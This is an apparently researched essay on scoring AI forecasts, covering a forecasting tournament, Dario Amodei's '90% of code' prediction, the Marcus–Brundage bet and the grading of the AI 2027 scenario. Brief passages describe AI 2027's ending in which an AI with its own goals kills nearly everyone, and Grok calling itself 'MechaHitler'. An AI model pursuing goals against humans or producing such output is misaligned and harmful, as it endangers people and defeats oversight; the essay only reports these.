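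By contrast, the forecasters expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the domain experts 0.60 million.

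In both fields, the specialists expected more from their own technology than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about these two climate questions, which helps explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. In deciding whom to believe about AI, the four AI results deserve more weight than the overall tie, though the four are closely related.

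Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that the rules were favored by the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Brooks's "no earlier than" dates benefit in the same way. The no-change rule would have missed the Olympiad gold, so its success on this mixture of questions is no reason to use it for AI.

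The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

### Short-term accuracy and views on extinction

The institute had hoped to use the resolved questions to decide whose judgement to trust on risks to humanity's survival, because forecasts of those risks can't be scored in time to be useful. Superforecasters had generally given lower risks than experts, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. If the more accurate individuals had tended to give higher or lower risks than the others, that would have been a reason to favour their estimates.

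The institute divided participants into four groups by short-term accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result does not prove that the two are unrelated. With 169 people, chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a smaller real one would go unnoticed. Luck also affects the accuracy scores. If it accounted for half of their variation, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14 and would probably be missed. Most participants were also selected for skill or expertise, so their ability varies less, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The result does weaken the claim that either optimists or pessimists about extinction deserve more trust because they made better short-term forecasts. It equally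 weakens the argument that superforecasters must be underestimating the danger from AI because they underestimated AI's mathematics scores.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, will have affirmed by then the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the domain experts 9%, though only five domain experts answered. The outcome will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he affirms it, but the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 if he doesn't.

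### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

Five specialists on one question are too few to represent expert opinion. Since June 2025 the institute has run a much larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Many of its questions resolve within a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends this kind of tracking because nobody can be calibrated on the arrival of AGI itself, and proposes frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. These would test short-range judgement on far more questions, though the 2022 tournament gives reason to doubt how much they would reveal about longer-range judgement.

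The panel's median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent results suggest the median expert "is substantially underestimating" AI progress.

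The institute cautioned that the benchmark's problems change over time and that scores on later sets may be lower, so this result did not formally settle either forecast. Half of all results should also be above a calibrated forecaster's median, and the median alone doesn't give the probability of the observed score. Without the rest of the distribution, a scorer can't tell whether 33% was a mild surprise or an extreme one.

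Forecasters in the tournament and in Hypermind's forecasts of MATH also underestimated progress. The AI Digest survey's volunteers, many of whom expected rapid progress, made benchmark errors in both directions. The tendency to underestimate therefore seems to depend on who is forecasting, and a reader can't safely correct every AI forecast upwards by the same amount.

Some of the panel's figures that look like probabilities are forecasts of vote shares. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. Critics pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, and the institute corrected its wording in November 2025. An expert could answer 23% while being nearly certain that another scenario would get more votes. A scorer can compare the answer with the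 eventual vote share but can't use it in the Brier formula as the probability that the scenario will happen.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a similar complaint about a later survey. The institute's summary, published in February 2026, reported that the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, argues that the full report gives a very different picture. Readers can check the original question and the distribution of answers instead of relying on either side's summary.

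By its eighth survey, in June 2026, the panel was also forecasting METR's time horizon over the near term, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Those forecasts should resolve much sooner than the ones about AGI, if METR can find tasks long enough to measure the models.

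## Company leaders' predictions and the 90% of code dispute

Readers could correct the institute's account of its panel because the survey questions were in writing. Company leaders mostly make their predictions in interviews and on stage, so a scorer has to work out what they predicted before grading it. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a remark about programming that several people have since tried to grade, and they disagree mainly about what he meant.

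### What Amodei said

On 10 March 2025 Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. According to the institute's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that "we are not far from the world" in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He also said that in twelve months we "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

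He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure. As long as such tasks remained, he expected AI to make programmers more productive, though he thought it would eventually take over those tasks too.

Three days later, Fortune (2025) quoted the "may" and explained that programmers would still be needed, but its photo caption reported Amodei as saying, without the "may", that AI would write all code within a year. The article also paraphrased "the code" in the first prediction as "all the code produced".

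Even with the exact words, a scorer has a lot to decide. Just before the prediction he said "what we are finding", which suggests that he was describing Anthropic, but the question was about jobs in general. He might have been counting every line AI produces or only the lines that programmers merge into a shared body of code. He didn't say whether a line still counts as AI's work after a person has rewritten half of it. He also gave no probability, though minutes earlier he had put his confidence at "70 or 80 percent" for a much vaguer forecast, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years.

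### Three readings

The most detailed grading is *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a little over seven months after the talk. Redwood based its estimates on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic's staff. It put AI's share of merged code at about 50% across the company, with a minority of teams near 90%. It thought the share was closer to 90% than to 50% when counting all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once and discarded.

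The evidence for the industry as a whole is weaker. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production.

Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. Anthropic said in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May.

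| Reading of "the code" | AI's share in autumn 2025 | AI's share in 2026 | Right by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All professional software | about 40%, or 20–25% of production code | 75% of new code at one large company, Google | no |
| Code merged at Anthropic | about 50% | over 80% in May | no |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | closer to 90% than to 50% | probably higher than in 2025 | perhaps |

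The middle reading seems the fairest. It accounts for the phrase "what we are finding", and most people mean merged code when they ask how much code an engineer has written. On that reading, the prediction was wrong, but Amodei was right to expect a steep rise. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, so anyone who expected little change was much further off.

Redwood Research called the Anthropic-only reading charitable. A reader discussing another grader's verdict, titled *Dario Amodei*, doubted that it was, because AI might write a larger share of the code at companies that produce routine software than at one creating something new. The reader acknowledged that Anthropic has extra reasons to use its own product.

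Redwood Research also tried to estimate the missing probability. If "three to six months" meant a median of about four and a half months, Amodei was giving the event roughly a 65% chance within six. A miss at 65% has a squared gap of 0.42, compared with 0.81 for a miss at 90%. The post's author guesses that a distribution stated at the time would have earned a little over one bit of credit against Amodei, in the unit that Christiano used for the Olympiad bet, but both forecasts in that comparison are reconstructions. The author also expected the 90% mark to arrive after 9 to 15 months, and May 2026 was about the fourteenth month. Unless the "over 80%" figure was actually above 90%, the author's forecast may have been slightly too early as well.

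The deadline for the second half of Amodei's prediction was March 2026. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the quotation, which the technology blog had saved a year earlier expecting it to look laughable. The post concluded that AI might well be generating over 90% of new lines, that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile", and that much of this code was for apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written. It offers no measurements, but its point about extra code shows that AI's share of new lines doesn't measure how much human coding AI has replaced. If programmers go on writing 100 lines and AI adds 1,000 new ones, AI's share is 91% although it hasn't replaced a single human line. If AI takes over 91 of the original 100 lines, its share is also 91%. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged that the prediction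 had not come true across the industry, but described it as a prediction about code that developers "previously churned out", which fits only the second case.

For the same reason, the share is a poor measure of productivity. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. One reader objected that merged code has to meet a company's standards, and said they would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold.

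As for "essentially all of the code", no outcome could have contradicted a statement that it "may" happen.

### Amodei's own account

In September 2025, as the six months ran out, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. Only the top of that range would make the prediction right. He then told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported only the stronger claim. Redwood Research, which quotes both remarks, blames Amodei more than the journalists because he never clearly corrected that claim.

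In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on how much such percentages mean. Amodei said that AI was already writing 90% of the code "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but called this "a very weak criterion". He listed stronger ones: AI writing all the code, then doing 90% of an engineer's whole job (including testing and setting up computers), then all of it, and finally a 90% fall in demand for engineers. He complained that people had taken his prediction to mean the last of these. The March 2025 transcript supports him on this point, since he said plainly then that programmers would still be necessary.

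It doesn't support "at some places". A single start-up that lets AI write nearly all its code would meet that standard, and some may have done so before he spoke. He also said he had made the prediction "eight or nine months" earlier, when it was more than ten months old, which would move the deadline about two months later.

Other people at Anthropic have been just as loose. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding tool Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. The official figure for May, four months later, was over 80%. The two figures may use different definitions, but the gap supports Redwood Research's advice to trust precise figures in official documents over remarks.

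Amodei has since made a similar prediction about one of the stronger criteria. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 he predicted AI would handle most software engineering from end to end in six to 12 months. That prediction comes due in January 2027, and "most" is again undefined. He told Patel that he expected AI to manage end-to-end coding in "one or two years". He may have meant two different thresholds, or he may have remembered one forecast differently.

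### A graded collection of predictions

Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded Amodei's remark along with 11 other predictions about 2025. Some came from well-known people, such as Elon Musk, and others from anonymous social media accounts. By a hand count, one was correct, one was partially correct and ten were false. Four of the ten "false" verdicts were qualified, for example as "false, but close".

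The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of today's AI, who had predicted that no system would solve more than four of ten difficult tasks. Once again, the correct prediction was that something would not happen. Only one of the 12 came with a probability, so nobody can measure calibration from the other 11. It gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025, and its squared gap was 0.36.

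Of the collection's 85 predictions, 73 (86%) had not yet come due and so have no verdict. Many of these will be hard to judge at any date. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, expected systems that act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026, but no test could establish that a system does this. By contrast, Guive Assadi gave a chance of under 30% that US unemployment would stay above 10% for any six months in the next five years. Official statistics will show whether that happens, though "under 30%" is only an upper limit on his probability.

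Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample. It favours specific claims about the near future, and Taylor notes that people who make notable claims of this kind tend to expect impressive progress. The 10 failures out of 12 therefore don't show how often people who discuss AI are wrong. Taylor's own entry failed in the other direction, by underestimating language models.

Some verdicts also depend on the grader's view of what matters. Taylor found Amodei's prediction false "in the relevant sense" and ruled out the number of lines as a measure, but Amodei had described the prediction to Patel as a share of lines. A grader who substitutes another measure, even a better one, is scoring a different prediction from the one the speaker made. The substitution probably didn't change the result here, since the share of merged lines also fell short of 90%.

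Choosing which predictions to count can distort a record far more than any single verdict. If an executive makes 40 predictions in a year and gets 28 right, a critic can list the 12 failures and the company can publicize the 28 successes. Both lists would be accurate, but a reader of either one couldn't tell that the executive is right 70% of the time. One reader of Taylor's post suggested a program that would remove this choice by gathering and grading every prediction by about a hundred influential people. People who grade their own predictions also choose how to judge them. Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. His summary of the year includes judgements that an admirer of GPT-5 would have made differently, such as that the model was "underwhelming".

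### Commercial interest and charity

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if they care about their score. A chief executive can win customers, staff and investors with a bold prediction, and loses little if it fails a year later. Anthropic sells the tool that was supposed to write the code. Redwood Research notes that Amodei had incentives to make progress seem fast and to say that his prediction had come true. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus extends the complaint to people who warn that dangerous AI is imminent, whose alarm he regards as "essentially free publicity" for the companies. Marcus also has an interest, since he has built much of his public reputation on scepticism.

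An interest doesn't make a prediction false, but it is a good reason not to let the speaker choose the meaning afterwards.

Redwood Research's post also makes a case for generosity. It expresses concern that it will discourage executives from making specific predictions, and promises to praise those who make them. Amodei gave a number and a date, so people could check his prediction and find it wrong. By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80% there", as quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. His figure looks like a probability but describes progress towards an undefined goal. The same article reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, considers AGI already achieved, if an AI agent that creates one briefly popular billion-dollar app is enough to qualify. Critics who punish only checkable claims will push executives towards vague ones like these. It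 is reasonable to give Amodei the benefit of the doubt about whose code he meant and to remember that he said "may", but not to extend his deadline.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

People who bet on a forecast must first agree on what it means, and Marcus has tried for years to get AI optimists to do so. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk over his forecasts of AGI. After Musk later guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million, according to Marcus in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Taylor grades Musk's guess "mostly false". During 2025, Musk said that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure".

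Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did agree to a bet. The terms, dated 30 December 2024, are in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow and discuss a new film; do the same for a new novel; write engaging, accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn a new video game within hours |
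| Experts | write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Brundage can't win unless AI can produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, even if it manages everything else. The tasks can be split among several systems, but not ten entirely separate ones. A panel that both men accept will decide whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The panel can count a task that nobody has attempted, so the result will depend partly on its opinion of what AI could have done.

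If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Let p be the chance that AI does eight tasks. Brundage breaks even when

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p), so p = 20/22 ≈ 91%

On a simple view, Brundage thought the chance was at least 91%. If he loses, the squared gap for that forecast will be at least 0.83. The odds imply only that Marcus thought the chance was at most 91%, so he could have believed it was 80% or 1%. Marcus and Brundage later added a note telling readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. His other statements are more informative, since he has flatly predicted that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027.

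The 91% is imprecise for Brundage too, because most people dislike large losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size. Suppose the winner kept the money, and Brundage had savings of $40,000 and would mind halving them as much as he would enjoy doubling them. He would then need to be about 93% sure before accepting the bet.

The actual terms have the opposite effect, because both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, and the result decides only which charity gets the money. Suppose they would have given the money away anyway, and Brundage thinks a dollar does 80% as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $4,000, and winning gains him $400. The break-even point is still 91%, but if the publicity is worth $1,000 to him whatever the result, he comes out ahead at any probability above 68%. The two men call the bet a contribution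 to public discussion, so a benefit of this kind may have influenced them. Brundage also described his confidence as strong, which is better evidence of his belief than the stakes are.

On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters together gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. They were almost certain that AI would be able to answer questions about a novel before 2030, and gave the proof task a 90% chance, so they presumably doubted that AI could do the harder tasks or meet the bet's earlier deadline.

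At the end of 2025, Marcus reported that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none. He is a party to the bet, but Taylor agreed that AI could perhaps pass a reading task and could not do four. Those assessments are now about ten months old. In her August 2026 review, Cotra found AI well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, which could help Brundage with the proofs but not with the books or screenplays. In July 2026, Shapira (2026) attacked Marcus's 2022 predictions in a segment of *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*, a partisan livestream about the dangers of AI. If those predictions failed, that would count against Marcus's record but would not settle this bet, which has almost 15 months to run.

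Bettors can remove much of the guesswork about their beliefs by publishing their probabilities with the stakes. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) agreed that Remmelt would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026 and receive $25,000 if there was one. The break-even probability is 5/30, or about 17%. Remmelt put the probability of a crash at about 25% and Marcus put it at about 4%, so both expected to profit. Nobody could have worked out either number from the odds.

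Their strict definition of a crash required at least two of three collapses, one of them a fall in OpenAI's annual revenue to below $1.6 billion. Remmelt could therefore lose the bet even if share prices fell sharply. He later cut his estimate of the chance of a crash from 25% to about one in eight because the companies' revenues kept growing. This changed his expected result from a $2,500 gain to a $1,250 loss, but he kept to the bet.

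## AI 2027 and the grading of a scenario

A scenario forecast is a detailed story, with dates and figures, that its writers offer as one plausible path the future could take. It covers far more events than a bet, usually without the agreed way of judging them that a bet requires. The best-known one about AI, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was published on 3 April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American laboratory is in the lead. OpenBrain's AI agents become gradually more useful during 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they automate programming and then AI research, so each generation builds the next one faster, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. By the end of that year OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best people at every mental task. In one ending, the race with China continues and AI kills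 nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and keeps its AI under control.

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. He and his colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped it and started again. They say they aimed for accuracy, but they call the result only "one of many possible futures".

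### Why the whole story was never likely

Each detail a writer adds can only lower the probability that the whole scenario is right. Suppose a scenario has 20 details, and each has a 90% chance of coming true if all the earlier ones have. The chance that all 20 come true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 80% per detail, it is about 1%.

The whole story also can't be more likely than its least likely detail. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026 but recorded months earlier, Filan asked Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, which parts the team had thought likely. Lifland said they had tried to choose the most likely option on the big points, such as the speed of progress and the government's involvement, and had then filled in details they knew were unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story, which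 limits the probability of the full story to at most 20%.

Choosing the most likely option every time causes a different problem, because it makes the whole story implausibly uneventful. Lifland gave the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome each month will never include one, but the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few surprises.

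Grading a scenario like AI 2027 as true or false teaches little, since its writers knew it would be false. A grader has to split it into separate predictions and judge how close each came to what happened.

### The story's year, the likeliest year and the median

Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected superintelligence in 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 8% chance of happening in 2026, 22% in 2027, 18% in 2028, 13% in 2029 and 39% later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. This forecaster can write a story set in 2027 and still think it 70% likely that the event will come later or never.

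Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when the project began but had moved to 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year and because changing the story "would be annoying". Other members had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the scenario as the fast end of what they expected, at about the 80th percentile for speed. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario explaining this.

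The median time for a whole project can also be much longer than the sum of the medians for its stages. If a project has two independent stages, each of which takes one year with 60% probability and ten years with 40%, the median for each stage is one year. But the chance that both are quick is only 36%, so the median for the whole project is 11 years. Lifland said in the interview that his medians for two milestones, an AI that can replace a company's programmers and an AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, were about three years apart, while his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. A writer who gives every stage its median length will tend to reach the end well before their own median date for it.

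### The pace multiplier

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each figure a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means it was half as fast. The table shows the main results, plus two multipliers from a later discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

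| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19, by the calculation below |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly ahead |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| METR's time horizon for coding, at 80% success | two different curves | between the two | 1.04 or 0.66 |
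| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | higher than the team now estimates | about the level once assumed for early 2025 | 0.17 |
| Computing power | steady growth | mostly on pace | about 1 |

The simplest calculation for SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing faults in real software, divides the gain that occurred by the gain that the scenario called for:

(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

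If the scenario's score rises in a straight line, this is also a ratio of times, since the line passes 74.5% after 19% of the period. The valuation figure is consistent with this reading, because OpenAI took about six months to reach a value that the scenario's company reached in under three.

The result depends on the grading date. By the end of 2025 the SWE-bench record was 80.9%, so AI had covered 68% of the distance in nine months. If "mid-2025" means the end of August, the scenario allowed five months for the whole distance, and actual progress was 0.68 × 5/9, or 0.38, times the scenario's pace. That is twice the earlier figure, and it may still be too low because of the benchmark's faulty tests.

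### How the total depends on the weights

The team's main estimate was that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on whether they used means or medians. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The gap arises because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, where the scenario did well. If those seven averaged exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged about 0.53 to produce a mean of 75%. The AI Futures Project preferred the category figures because the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, not how much computing power there is. That is a good reason, and another is that the seven predictions are likely to be right or wrong together. The team also put the less flattering number first,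 which counts in its favour.

The choice matters because the team used the multiplier to redate the rest of the story. In the scenario, AI progresses from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Dividing the time since April 2025 by the pace gives the following dates.

| Pace | Source of the figure | Programming automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | lowest category figure | April 2028 | December 2029 |
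| 65% | headline | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | mean of single predictions | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 84% | median of single predictions | April 2027 | July 2028 |

The same 15 results can therefore support starting dates a year apart. The team also adjusted the 65% dates for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, which moved them to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

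A pace of 65% is close to what Kokotajlo had said he expected, although it sounds like a large error. The story's AI passes the human level in mid-2027, 27 months after publication. His median was 2028, and the middle of that year is 39 months after publication, which implies a pace of 27/39, or about 0.69. The comparison is rough because he might have expected the delay to come later than 2025. Alexander thought of the story as an 80th-percentile case for speed, so for him a pace below 1 was likely from the start.

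### Two measurements that depend on the baseline

The entry for METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, has two multipliers because the original graph of its predicted growth contained an error. The team published that graph in April 2025, with a forecasting model released alongside the story. The graph's curve was steeper than a typical model run in which AI automates programming in March 2027. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as in the typical run and 0.66 times as fast as on the published curve.

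The forecast to score is the published graph, since nobody outside the team could have relied on a curve they hadn't seen. It is still useful to know that the model did better. The team also had some choice over the "central" run, because the model produces many runs and they had to select one that matched the story's date. They reported both multipliers, which at least lets readers decide which to use.

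The lowest number, 0.17, is for how much AI speeds up AI research, the most important quantity in the scenario because it drives the intelligence explosion. Second Thoughts first reported that the speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. It argued that the 65% average hid this failure behind less relevant measures such as data centre construction.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that most of the shortfall came from the starting point, because when they wrote the scenario they overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. An experiment by METR later found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of that period. To use invented numbers, suppose the team had thought that AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.20 in April 2025 and that the multiplier would reach 1.40 by the end of the year, but the true values were 1.03 and 1.23.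 Progress would then cover 0.03 of the expected 0.20 if measured from the mistaken start, a pace of 0.15, and the full 0.20 if measured from the true start, a pace of 1.

The reply is correct about the slope, and Second Thoughts corrected its post, but the error remains. A forecaster who misjudges the present by most of a year's progress will be late for every threshold that depends on the level, including the one at which AI research begins to speed itself up. The true values are also uncertain, because nobody observes this speed-up directly. Lifland called the team's figure "more of an educated guess".

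### Revisions during 2026

By spring the financial measures had caught up. Lifland wrote in the same discussion that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than in February, and that the leading companies' valuations were close to the $1 trillion the scenario gives for April 2026. In August the team graded the scenario again and estimated, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that events were moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. By the arithmetic used above, that pace would put the automation of programming between March and September 2027.

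Kokotajlo's own dates became later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that between the end of 2025 and April 2026 his median for an AI that can replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change was based partly on measurements, such as a faster trend in METR's time horizons. It was also based on a change of judgement, as Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he cut the time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

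The AI Futures Project titled its update of 10 November 2026 "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The update followed a METR report, published five days earlier, on the pace of research inside Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check how strong it is.

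Others who follow the same evidence disagree with the new date. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a post on his AI newsletter, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that the scenario and similar forecasts rely on benchmarks made of tidy tasks. He reported that on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implies. If he is right, a pace multiplier calculated from benchmarks overstates how closely reality has followed the scenario.

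If an intelligence explosion happens in 2027, many people will remember the title of the April 2025 scenario and forget that Kokotajlo gave later dates after it came out. A fair score would cover each of these forecasts for as long as it stood.

### Objections to the grading

Like Brooks, the team graded its own work, so an outside review is a helpful check. *Checking in on AI-2027* was more generous than the team, concluding in autumn 2025 that reality was about one month behind the scenario and that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September. Covering five months of the scenario in six months is a pace of 0.83. But at least one prediction had clearly missed, because the SWE-bench record was still below the scenario's 85% at the end of the year.

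The verdicts on the story's descriptive passages are less precise than the multipliers. In the February grading, the team comments on nine passages, by a hand count, and clearly reports only one miss. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead, and the actual lead was zero to two months. The team judged a passage about AI agents "fairly accurate", although it described people instructing agents through workplace chat programs and few were doing so. It said that another passage, about the written rules companies give their models, had already been true at publication. A reader objected that the claim about companies updating models "frequently" didn't define the word, and gave it a B or B minus. The team left open the scenario's claim that models in normal use will no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself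 "MechaHitler", partly but not wholly because users had prompted it. Verdicts like these show that the story resembled what happened, but an author could have given similar verdicts on a somewhat worse story.

A multiplier also can't replace a probability. It shows how far reality was from the story, but not how surprised the authors should be, and the Brier formula can't score it. The authors publish probabilities elsewhere. Lifland said in the interview that Kokotajlo then gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. The squared gap for that forecast will be 0.64 if AGI arrives by then and 0.04 if it doesn't, provided that somebody settles what counts as AGI.

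The forecasting model attracted technical criticism, above all from the blogger titotal. Lifland told Filan that titotal had made some good points, which led the team to change the model, but was too dismissive of this kind of work. He also conceded a major weakness. The model's dates depend on how much less time each doubling of the time horizon takes than the one before, and he had set that number partly by intuition. In a simplified calculation where the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months if each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, but after 400 months if each takes 99% as long.

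A reader of Second Thoughts raised the most serious difficulty, which is that AI 2027 tells two stories. Progress continues much as before until early 2027, and then AI suddenly takes over most office work. Success in the first story is weak evidence for the second. Someone who expects AI to improve steadily and spread slowly through the economy could have written nearly the same account of 2025, so the accuracy of that account does little to favour either view. Lifland replied to a similar point in Second Thoughts that useful evidence would appear before the two views diverged completely, though people would have to look for it carefully. The obvious thing to measure is the speed-up of AI research, which the team has found harder to measure than any other quantity.

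### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Much of the trust in AI 2027 comes from an earlier scenario. In August 2021, 16 months before ChatGPT became widely known, Kokotajlo published an essay describing each year from 2022 to 2026. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo foresaw excitement about chatbots, revenue that quickly repaid the cost of training, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and groups of AI agents that check one another's work, which he called "bureaucracies". He also foresaw American limits on chip exports to China, though he dated them to 2024 and they came in 2022.

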